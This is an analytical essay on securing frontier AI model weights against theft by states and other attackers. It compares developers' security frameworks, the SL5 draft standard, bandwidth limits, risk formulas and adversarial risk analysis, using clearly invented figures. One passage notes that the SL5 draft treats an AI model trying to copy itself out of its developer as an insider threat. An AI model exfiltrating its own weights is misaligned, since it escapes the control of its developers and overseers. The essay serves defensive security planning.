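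Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are more demanding. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could fully automate AI research. For the latter models, it wants developers to show that even teams backed by "top-tier states" would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe if they stole the weights. That goal seems to require more than SL4, because RAND designed SL4 for standard state operations and a leading state could well make stealing such a model a top priority. Anthropic says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, because those inside it would not have to treat one another as threats. The choice of attacker would then depend partly on international agreements.

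Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For models that can automate AI research, its own plan includes ambitious security research aimed at the best-resourced attackers but doesn't specify a security level. It makes a firmer promise for the case where it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained.

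Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, uses RAND's levels but adopts only their goals, not their lists of measures. It recommends a level it calls "2+" for models that could cause severe harm through misuse. This is SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of its research teams.

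Google DeepMind's reasons for 2+ differ by type of misuse. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it argues that the groups who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be as capable of theft as an OC3 group. This assumes that the thief is also the user, but a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them, or lose control of its copy. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want the model but argues that society could adapt and automate its defences, so the harm that higher security would do to innovation is probably not justified.

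OpenAI is harder to compare because version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties security controls to "High" and "Critical" levels of capability instead of RAND's classes of attacker. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes that version among the 12 company policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists weight security as a common element. OpenAI also had a newer *Frontier Governance Framework* by July 2026, so the earlier document may not reflect all its current commitments.

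| Document | Model capability | Security | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, own plan, July 2026 | Helps with known or new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | At least ASL-3 | Non-state attackers, under the 2025 standard |
| Anthropic, own plan | Automates AI research | Ambitious security research | No class promised |
| Anthropic, recommendation for the industry | Helps with new kinds of weapons, or automates AI research | Roughly SL4 | The strongest plausible attackers outside a safety regime, possibly including states |
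| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Enables severe misuse | SL2+ | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerates AI progress | SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| Google DeepMind | Automates AI research | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Most standard state operations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | OpenAI's own standards | No RAND class |

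Google DeepMind may also depart from its recommended levels. For example, it may accept weaker security if other companies don't protect similar models any better, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind commits to SL5 for any model.

### The draft standard for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what SL5 might require. They published version 0.1 in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project involving AI developers, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government specialists. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on preparations that take years, such as constructing secure buildings, influencing chip designs and setting up staff vetting.

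The draft assumes the attacker is an OC5 operation, as RAND defines it, with a budget of up to $1 billion. It also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a form of insider threat, but doesn't yet include measures specific to it.

The main intended user is a developer close to automating AI research. The SL5 network has no connection to outside networks, so a protected model can't serve customers over the internet, but such a developer would get most of the model's value from using it inside the company. The network can connect several of the developer's sites through encrypted links, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

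Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those for training and running the model. Each enclave must be in a single building and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Most research takes place outside the enclaves, where researchers and AI agents can use a model's answers but can't read its weights.

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to prevent theft even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, so they suggest keeping outputs small, for example by sending out only the model's answer without its intermediate reasoning. Any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical storage.

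Thiergart and colleagues leave several questions open in their draft. They don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data, or whether long-distance links can withstand a state even with two encryption devices. If such links can't be secured, training one model across several distant sites may be impractical. Current commercial AI chips also don't meet all the requirements, and their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for. The draft doesn't set a figure for the limit on outgoing data, which should depend on the model's size and the attacker.

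### A bound that doesn't depend on the budget

The limit on outgoing data allows a calculation that doesn't involve the attacker's skill or money. Suppose the weights occupy one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the hardware lets out at most 1 megabit (a million bits) per second. The limit is a figure chosen for illustration. Copying the file then takes at least

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

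An attacker with $1 billion has to wait as long as one with $1,000. The time is proportional to the size of the file and inversely proportional to the limit:

| Limit on outgoing data | Minimum time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

The attacker achieves the minimum copying time only by using the link's full capacity. If it uses a tenth of that capacity to avoid attention, copying the file at 1 megabit per second takes two and a half years.

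The bound rests on three assumptions, and a well-funded attacker can try to defeat each of them. The first is that the limit holds. An attacker that tampered with the hardware before delivery might be able to raise it, which is one reason the draft also requires checks on suppliers. The second is that the limit applies to all the enclaves together. If four enclaves hold the same weights and each can send out 1 megabit per second, an attacker inside all four could take a different quarter of the file from each and finish in 23 days.

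The calculation also assumes that the weights can leave only through the link. But under the draft, large transfers between enclaves travel on physical storage, and an attacker who could steal and decrypt that storage wouldn't need the link. The bound also doesn't cover someone who trains an imitation on the model's answers, because that person never copies the weights.

The last assumption is that the file can't shrink. A paper from January 2026 finds that compression weakens this assumption.

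Even if all three assumptions hold, 93 days may not be long enough. RAND gives an OC4 operation a year and an OC5 operation several years, so either could wait out the 93 days unless the developer noticed it. The developer would have to limit the transfer rate to about 85 kilobits per second to make copying one terabyte take three years. The delay needed also depends on how soon a comparable model will be free to download. If that will happen in six months, a copy that takes a year is worth little to the thief.

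A low bandwidth limit also restricts legitimate use. If a token takes up about four bytes of plain text, 1 megabit per second allows roughly 31,000 tokens per second. That might be enough for a research team that keeps most of its work inside the enclave. A public service producing a hypothetical 10 million tokens per second would need 320 megabits per second, which would let one terabyte leave in about seven hours. This trade-off helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits in 2024. Some thought the limits would be very useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

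### "Would hold" is also a likelihood judgement

Except in special cases like the limit on data, a claim that a defence would hold is a claim about probability. RAND's definitions reflect this. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their attackers, and the definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 cover only "most" operations. A defence that stops 60% of standard state operations and one that stops 99% could both meet the definition of SL4.

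The difference between them matters more as attempts become more frequent. Suppose a developer wants a 90% chance of keeping its weights safe for ten years. Its defences must stop about 99% of independent OC4 operations if it faces one a year, and about 99.9% if it faces ten a year. The developer can't tell which standard it needs without estimating how often states will try, and fixing the attacker's capacity was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

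Supporters can reply that they no longer have to guess a government's secret intentions, which is the harder part of the problem. The developer can also state its target, such as stopping 99% of OC4 operations, so that others can dispute or test it.

### Who chooses the attacker

The $1 billion attacker is an assumption. RAND developed its five attacker classes in consultation with experts and describes them as points along a continuum. A $100 million operation would fall between OC4, with a maximum budget of $10 million, and OC5, with a maximum of $1 billion. SL4 may not stop such an operation, but stopping it doesn't require all of SL5. There is too little public evidence about state operations to show how often one of this size occurs.

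People who pay for the defences may also prefer to assume a weaker attacker. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the way the nuclear commission had revised its design basis threat. It found that the commission's consultations with the industry made it look as though the commission had changed the threat to suit what companies considered reasonable to defend against. AI developers have a similar incentive, and they choose which attacker to plan for in their own frameworks.

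A fixed description of the attacker also goes out of date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 study, warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers who have few resources.

A developer can depend less on a single assumed attacker by estimating how large an operation its defences would stop. It might conclude that they would probably hold against a team of ten working for three months, but not against 100 people working for a year. It could repeat this estimate as attackers gain new tools. Boards and governments would still have to decide which attacker the developer ought to withstand, but they would have a clearer basis for doing so.

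### What a level leaves out about spending

RAND says its levels don't in themselves imply how much security a developer should achieve. Suppose, using invented figures, that moving from SL3 to SL4 would cost $300 million and that a theft would do $5 billion of damage, including harm to other people. The move is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of theft over the life of the defences by more than 6 percentage points. If the extra measures matter only against states, and there is a 5% chance that a state will try, even perfect defences would cost more than they saved on average. The choice of level therefore depends on how likely an attack is, even if no one states that likelihood.

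The estimate matters less when the possible harm is very large. If a theft could do $500 billion of damage, reducing its likelihood by only 0.06 percentage points would justify the same $300 million. This is the best argument for tying security levels to capability thresholds, since a developer may not need a precise likelihood to decide that a model with catastrophic potential warrants SL4. Google DeepMind still weighs the cost when it recommends 2+ for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks and might attract well-resourced states.

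A level also does little to help a developer that can afford only some of its measures. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which contributed most to security. A developer between SL3 and SL4 still needs an attack tree, or some estimate of how much each measure would reduce the attacker's chances, to decide which measure to add next.

Fixing the attacker's capacity also leaves out the value of policies that make an attack less likely. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. The respondents rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as most important. Successful deterrence would reduce the number of attempts without changing the attackers' capacity,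 so an analysis that assumes the attack will happen can't measure its value.

### Testing whether the defence holds

Supporters can point out that a hired team can test the defences without waiting for a real theft. If an independent team with a set budget reaches the weights, that is strong evidence against the claim that the defences would stop an attacker of that capacity.

Failed tests are weaker evidence than successful ones. If ten independent tests all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 26%, because a 26% chance would produce ten failures in a row about one time in twenty. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 failures in a row. At RAND's maximum of $10 million for an OC4 operation, 59 full-scale tests could cost $590 million, and no one is likely to pay for even one $1 billion test of SL5.

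Testers can get round part of this problem by starting with inside access. RAND's measures for SL3 include testing by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code, which also tests what an insider could do. For SL4, RAND adds testers with experience of intelligence agencies and repeated attempts to extract the weights. A small team that starts with an employee's access can stand in for a larger one that would have spent months getting it. Engineers can test some defences more directly, for instance by sending data out of an enclave as fast as possible and checking whether the bandwidth limit holds. However, testers can't use a technique that only a foreign intelligence agency knows.

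The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier security testing, calibrated to particular adversaries, as the second most cost-effective priority. They ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits, and they disclose that they could benefit from the recommendations.

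Current frameworks leave much of the judgement to developers. Anthropic promises an outside review of its risk reports at least when both a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits important information. It also commissions a roughly annual outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were good. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the higher security bar for misuse but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief or site security manager would certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, the regulator both describes the attacker and runs the mock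 assault.

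## Whether a state attack can be given a likelihood

A developer that plans for a fixed attacker still has to decide how much to spend, which depends partly on how likely a state is to attack. This is hard to estimate because a state can look at the defences before it chooses a target, so changing the defences changes what it does. A state also hides its resources and successes, which leaves little evidence. More has been written about how attackers respond to defences, because American officials spent years trying to calculate the risk of terrorism.

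### The formula for terrorism risk

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to divide limited money among a very large number of possible targets. Several of the methods for setting priorities used one formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm from a successful attack. For model weights, multiplying a 20% yearly chance of an attack, a 10% chance that it succeeds and $5 billion of harm (invented figures) would give a risk of $100 million a year.

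Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects among other things that the formula ignores correlations among its three terms. Suppose a developer's defences usually give an attacker a 4% chance of success, but the chance rises to 40% for one month a year while the company moves equipment between data centres (again, these figures are invented). An attacker that strikes at a random time has the year's average chance of success, 7%, while one that watches and waits for the move has a 40% chance.

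Cox also objects that risks estimated this way can't simply be added together. If two data centres hold the same weights, a state that has stolen one copy gains nothing by stealing the other, so the sum of the two risks overstates the harm. The scores are also a poor guide to dividing a budget, because a high score for one site doesn't show how much a million dollars would reduce the risk there. He considers the numbers for all three terms inherently subjective and ambiguous.

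DHS's first *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, completed in 2006, ranked 28 disease agents by risk and treated an attacker's choices as chance events. Experts gave probabilities for each stage of an attack, including the terrorists' choice of target and pathogen, much as they would for an earthquake or a reactor failure. The National Research Council, which advised the US government on scientific questions, reviewed the work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and found problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way the model represented terrorists' behaviour.

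Five members of the review committee illustrated the second problem in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts using the method before September 2001. The experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. But al-Qaeda looked for the best way to achieve its aims rather than picking a plan at random.

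The analogy is slightly unfair, since any single scenario in a long list will have a small probability even if the total is large. It is more useful for showing that the probabilities should be concentrated on the attacks that suit the attacker. Parnell and colleagues wanted models that predict the terrorists' likely actions from their aims and constraints. In one of the three techniques they describe, the defender makes an investment the attacker can see, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts with whatever the investment has made available.

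Two years later, in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), the National Research Council judged DHS's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, because they drew on extensive data and analysts had checked them against events. It found none of the department's other methods adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested their validity or reliability. The council noted that an intelligent adversary makes threat, vulnerability and consequence depend on one another, and recommended that DHS consider alternatives to fixed probabilities.

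Even so, the National Research Council told DHS to keep threat, vulnerability and consequence, but to treat risk as "a function of" the three rather than their simple product. Its position is milder than Cox's. A developer can follow this advice by organising what it knows under the three terms, then checking how each changes when the others do.

### Estimates that an attacker can upset

An attacker that learns of a risk estimate can make it wrong. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and chooses the middle attack. It avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed. The top two attacks then have a probability of zero, whatever the ranking.

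Conversely, an attacker that is unsure what would work may defer to the defender's experts and try whichever attack they rated most likely to succeed. The ranking then appears accurate, but a random one would have appeared just as accurate if the attacker had followed it.

A developer can keep its risk assessment secret, though an intruder who has spent months in its network may have read it. Secrecy also doesn't solve the problem of an attacker who can wait for better odds. Brown and Cox point out that "the probability of success, given an attack" has no definite value until the analyst specifies under what conditions the attacker would go ahead. An agency that waits for a 40% chance of success has a higher success rate than one that settles for 10%, but it attacks less often.

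Past attacks can mislead a defender even when the record is complete. Brown and Cox give hypothetical data for two kinds of attack and two kinds of attacker:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Weak attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each kind of attacker succeeds about twice as often with B as with A, but B looks safer overall because weak attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. A defender that can't tell strong attackers from weak ones sees only the last row, so it would strengthen its defences against A. If this pushes attackers from A to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

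Strong attackers who knew this may have stayed with A because it gave them something that B didn't. The example still applies to an AI developer's security logs, which record many attempts by amateurs and perhaps a few by states. Defenses that have stopped 89% of recorded intruders on one route may have stopped hardly any of the capable ones.

### Two sites with the same weights

Suppose a developer keeps its weights at two sites, and a state's attack would have a 20% chance of success at site A and a 15% chance at site B. (All the figures for the two sites are invented.) The state can mount only one operation and knows both chances, so it attacks A.

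The developer now makes A harder to attack, which cuts the state's chance of success there to 10%. The state therefore switches to B, where its chance is 15%. The risk falls by 5 percentage points, rather than the 10 it would have fallen by if the state had still attacked A. The probability of an attack on B rises from 0 to 100%, although nothing at B has changed. The attacker in the example tree likewise switched to the insider path because the foothold was expensive.

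The two sites could also belong to different companies. If a state would accept any company's frontier model, a developer that invests in security shifts some of the danger to its competitors. Its chance of being attacked therefore depends on how its defences compare with theirs, which it may not know.

An attacker can also switch to another asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an organisation might protect its weights more strongly than its algorithmic insights if it thinks attackers want the weights more. But once the weights are well protected, that judgement can stop being true. A state with enough chips to train its own models might go after the insights instead, and the experts in that study considered attacks through people highly feasible for every class of attacker. The developer would see fewer threats to its weights and might wrongly conclude that the state had lost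 interest.

### Modelling the attacker's decision

In reality the developer doesn't know what the state believes about the two sites. *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, a 2009 paper by David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks, offers a way to include that uncertainty. Banks had served on the committee that reviewed the bioterrorism assessment. In the paper's method, the analyst advises only one side and treats the other side's aims and beliefs as uncertain. Standard game theory usually assumes that each side knows a good deal about what the other wants, and it looks for a pair of strategies that neither would change.

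The analyst writes down the choice the attacker faces, then gives a probability distribution for each thing that affects it, such as how much the attacker values the weights and how likely it thinks each attack is to succeed. A computer draws one value from each distribution, finds the attacker's best option given those values, and repeats this many times. The share of runs in which the attacker chooses a given site is the defender's probability of an attack on that site. The analyst repeats the simulation for each defence being considered, because a defence may change the attacker's choice.

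For the two sites, suppose the state's estimate for A could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and its estimate for B anywhere from 5% to 25%. All values in each range are equally likely and the two are independent. Suppose also that the state's estimates are correct. The results are:

| | Before | After the developer takes 10 points off A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the state attacks A | 72% | 28% |
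| Chance that the state attacks B | 28% | 72% |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 21.4% | 16.4% |

An analyst who treated the 72% as fixed would expect the new defence to reduce the chance of success by about 7 points. Allowing for the state's response, the reduction is 5 points. The result no longer changes from one certainty to another, as it did when the developer knew exactly what the state believed.

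Cox had recommended a simpler version of this idea in 2008. In his two-level models, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses the defence with the best outcome after that response. Adversarial risk analysis adds uncertainty about what the attacker considers best.

The method still requires judgement. Instead of guessing the probability of an attack directly, the analyst has to guess what the attacker wants and believes, and a foreign government hides both. The attacker may also be predicting what the defender will do, and the defender may be predicting that prediction, so the analyst has to decide how many rounds to model. The example also assumes that the state will attack one of the sites. Whether it attacks at all depends on how much it wants the weights, what else it could do with the same people and what consequences it would face if caught.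 The method is therefore more useful for comparing defences than for estimating the yearly chance of theft.

### Can a probability allow for what only the attacker knows?

Defenders of the traditional approach think the same kind of probability can be used for intelligent attackers as for other hazards. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) argued that every probability depends on what the person stating it currently knows. They saw no fundamental difference between terrorism and natural disasters in this respect. They also considered expected harm a useful first indication of the risk.

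Brown and Cox answered with another hypothetical example. An attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance, and both sides know these odds. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which reduces the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000.

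Since B looks twice as likely to succeed, an analyst would ordinarily predict B and advise the defender to concentrate on it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it learns B would succeed and chooses it. Otherwise it tries A, which works 30% of the time. Brown and Cox calculate that concentrating on B would then save 540,000 lives on average, and protecting against both would save 576,000.

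Their figures also give the expected deaths if the attacker can find out nothing useful, and if it can learn whether each plan would work and chooses A when both would.

| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths if the defender concentrates on B | Expected deaths if it protects lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
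| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability of an attack using A is 0, 40% or 30% in the three cases. A defender who doesn't know which case applies can't settle on one figure. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means listing the probabilities that fit what the defender knows and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here the worst results are 342,000 and 144,000 expected deaths, so the defender should protect against both.

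Ezell objected in a published letter that intelligence analysts estimating the probability of an attack already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have.

The defender can't know what the attacker's research will reveal, but it can know that the attacker might do research and average over the possible results. Brown and Cox do this when they calculate the 60% and 40% chances of attack in the middle case. They accept that the research can be modelled. Their example shows that an analyst who ignores it can get the probabilities badly wrong, but it doesn't show that a defender can't assign probabilities at all.

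Ezell's side could also give each of the three cases a probability. If the defender considers the two cases with research equally likely, concentrating on B is better only if the defender is more than about 66% sure that the attacker can find out nothing useful. A defender that puts this chance anywhere between 10% and 50% can protect against both without refining its estimate. A defender whose range is 40% to 90% needs to know more. If it chooses the option with the least bad worst case, it does so out of caution rather than because the evidence favors that option.

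That policy works well for dividing a fixed budget, but it gives little guidance on how much to spend on preventing weight theft. A developer could always justify spending more by imagining a more capable state.

In the third row, the attacker gives up if it learns that neither plan would work, which happens 28% of the time. Brown and Cox conclude that a defender may sometimes reduce the threat by revealing credible information about its defences. A developer might, for example, announce that its weight store had survived an attack by an outside team, without explaining how.

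### Resources that the developer can't see

Modeling an attacker's choices requires some idea of what the attacker can do, and much of what states can do is secret. RAND warned that its scores may be too low because of this secrecy. It also noted that sophisticated groups, most of them linked to states, usually stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. A study of detected operations will therefore undercount attacks, especially the most advanced ones.

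States can also know of attack techniques years before they are published. In 1974, IBM engineers designing a cipher discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack that the US National Security Agency already knew. The engineers kept it secret at the government's request, and academic researchers published it only around 1990. An expert estimating the agency's abilities from the open literature in 1980 would have missed a method it had known for at least six years.

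Cost estimates also mislead when an agency already owns the tools. In an invented example, a tool cost $2 million to develop and costs $50,000 to use again. A state values a set of weights at $1 million and expects a 10% chance of success, so its expected gain is $100,000. An analyst who counts the development cost will conclude that the attack isn't worthwhile, but the agency has already spent that money and will go ahead because another use costs only $50,000.

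The next use may still be expensive, however. If it carries a 10% chance that defenders discover the tool, and a replacement would cost another $2 million, the agency must also count an expected loss of $200,000. It may then save the tool for a target it values more. Low running costs are a good reason to distrust estimates based on price, but they don't prove that a state will attack everyone it can.

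Some figures on the scale of state cyber operations are public. RAND cites press reporting that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. It also cites a remark by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year. These figures vary in reliability, and at least one came from a government with an interest in making its rivals look formidable.

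More importantly, they are totals. Suppose a state carries out 200 operations a year, and each one that targets a given developer has an independent 10% chance of stealing its weights. If one operation in 100 targets that developer, the developer faces two attempts a year and has a 19% chance of losing its weights. If the share is one in 1,000, the chance is about 2%. (The shares and the 10% are invented.) Better information about the total would narrow this range very little. The developer needs to know the share, which depends on priorities that the state keeps secret.

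### The public record of thefts

The second International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. No developer or government appears to have confirmed one between then and early October 2026. Several other kinds of incident are easy to mistake for one:

| What happened | Examples | What the recipient got |
|---|---|---|
| Someone passed on a copy they had received legitimately | Meta's LLaMA in 2023; a Mistral model in 2024 | The weights |
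| A rival trained its own model on another model's answers (distillation) | OpenAI's allegation against DeepSeek in 2025 | An imitation, not a copy of the weights |
| Someone took trade secrets or source code | The Lapsus$ group's theft of Microsoft code in 2022; US charges against a former Google engineer in 2024 | Designs, code or know-how |

RAND was referring to these two leaks when it counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, or arguably two. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone posted it online within about a week. Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked its model. Both cases show that each authorised recipient is another possible source of a leak. They are much weaker evidence of whether a state could break into a company that does not share its weights.

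Distillation can harm a developer as much as a theft, but it requires different defences. The thefts of code and designs are closer to espionage, and show that both outsiders and insiders have stolen valuable secrets from well-defended companies. A developer could reasonably raise its estimate of the danger because of them, but it shouldn't count them as thefts of weights, which are harder to move.

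### What silence is worth

A developer may feel reassured by the absence of confirmed thefts. How reassured it should be depends on how many thefts would become public.

Suppose, as an invented example, that four frontier developers have each operated for five years (20 developer-years) and nobody has reported a theft. If each had a yearly chance of theft *p*, and every theft became public, the probability of no reported thefts would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 14% and lower when *p* is higher, so 14% is the usual 95% upper bound on *p*. Even with complete disclosure, this record would therefore be consistent with a yearly chance of one in eight.

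If only some thefts become public, the bound rises:

| Share of thefts that become public | 95% upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| All | 14% |
| Half | 28% |
| One in four | 56% |
| One in ten | No bound |

In the last row, the absence of public thefts doesn't rule out any annual rate of theft at the usual 5% threshold. If every developer lost its weights every year and one theft in ten became public, there would still be about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing no public theft in 20 developer-years. Ruling out even that rate would take at least 29 developer-years without a public theft.

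Delays in disclosure weaken the evidence further. If every theft became public, but only after two years, the last two years at each of the four developers would provide no evidence. Only 12 developer-years would count, and the bound would rise from 14% to 22%.

A lack of reported thefts can shift an analyst's opinion even when it sets no bound on the likelihood. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of theft from a developer is either 2% or 20%, and considers the two equally likely. If every theft becomes public, 20 developer-years without a report reduce the probability that 20% is correct from 50% to under 2%. If only one theft in ten becomes public, the probability falls only to 41%.

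The share of thefts that becomes public depends heavily on the thief. Someone who posts the weights online reveals the theft, so the public record sets a rough limit on how often this happens. A criminal who demands a ransom may reveal it too. A state that wants to use a model quietly has a strong reason to hide its copy, and the developer may not know that the weights were stolen. Laws that require developers to report thefts would raise the share, but only by exposing thefts that developers had noticed.

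The calculation also treats all 20 years as alike. Frontier models have become more valuable to a state and defences have changed, so the early years may be a poor guide to the next one. Brown and Cox quote a related warning from an evaluation of a US military system for predicting political crises. Simple models scored well by assuming that current conditions would continue, but they missed every new outbreak of conflict. An analyst who predicts "no confirmed theft" every year would likewise be right each time until the first confirmed theft.

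### Ten attempts

Even a good estimate for one attempt doesn't settle the chance of theft over many. Ten attempts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success if they are independent, but only a 10% chance if they all depend on the same weakness. (The figures in these examples are invented.)

Real attempts probably fall between the two. Suppose the developer doesn't know how good its defences are. There is a 90% chance that they are strong and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a 10% chance that they have a serious flaw and each attempt has a 55% chance. The average for a single attempt is still 10%. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 46%, because most of the repeated attempts against the flawed defences are unnecessary.

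Learning from failed attempts, by contrast, raises the chance of success. If the state begins with a 10% chance and gains two percentage points from each failure, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If an analyst knows only that each attempt has a 10% chance, and not how the attempts are connected, the chance of at least one success could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. It would be 100% if exactly one of ten methods was bound to work and the state tried them all.

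One agency's operations are likely to share tools, staff and blind spots, so counting them as independent will often overstate the risk. Operations by agencies of rival countries are closer to independent. Five states that try twice each therefore pose a greater risk than one that tries ten times, if all the agencies are equally capable and none learns from its failures.

### What can be estimated and what can't

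These difficulties don't affect every quantity equally:

| Quantity | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The chance that a given team gets past a given defence | An estimate, from repeated tests, but only for techniques the testers can use |
| The effect of hardening one site on attacks elsewhere | A conditional estimate, if the analyst can describe what the attacker wants and knows |
| The yearly chance of a theft that ends with the weights online | An upper bound from the public record, if conditions stay similar |
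| The chance of at least one success in a known number of attempts | A range, which is wide unless the analyst knows how the attempts are related |
| The yearly chance of a theft that the thief keeps secret | A bound only if the analyst can say how many such thefts come to light |
| The chance that a particular state orders an attack this year | Neither an estimate nor a useful bound from public evidence |
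| The chance of success with a technique that only the state knows | Neither |

An expert can still give a number for the last two rows, and it would be a probability in Ezell and colleagues' sense because it would express what the expert believes. But public events would hardly ever correct it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one expert thinks a certain state has a 3% yearly chance of attacking each developer and another thinks it is 30%. Both accept that one attack in ten succeeds and that one successful theft in ten becomes public. Twenty developer-years without a public theft would be 99% likely if the first expert were right and 94% likely if the second were. The developer could learn far more from an intelligence agency that knew what the state was trying to collect than from the absence of public thefts.

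## Whether raters agree and whether scores predict attacks

Researchers can hardly tell from the public record which of two experts is right about how often states attack. They can test ratings of ordinary software flaws much better, because many people score the same flaws and attackers later exploit some of them.

### People who rate the same flaw

CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws, should produce agreement if any scale does. The rater answers a few defined questions about a flaw that exists, and has a manual to consult. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS and had done so for 6.5 years on average. Each scored four of eight common security problems. The researchers concentrated on three questions:

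| Question | What the participants rated | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack come over a network? | A flaw in the Chrome browser | About 70% yes |
| | A flaw in Adobe Acrobat | About 40% yes |
| Does a legitimate user have to do something? | Malicious code in a link | 76% yes |
| | Malicious code stored on a web page | 58% yes |
| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component's security domain? | Five different flaws | About 40% yes each time |

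The last row is the most worrying because the participants split in nearly the same way on all five flaws, even though the official examples give "yes" as the right answer for two of them and "no" for the other three.

Such disagreements can change a severity rating. For example, two raters might agree that anyone can easily attack a flaw over the internet, with limited harm to confidentiality and integrity. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, the flaw scores 5.4, or "medium", if a rater decides that a user has to act and that the harm stays within one domain. It scores 7.2, or "high", if a rater decides that no user has to act and that the harm spreads beyond that domain.

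Individual raters were also inconsistent over time. When 59 participants rated two of the same problems again nine months later, 68% put at least one in a different severity class. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed class.

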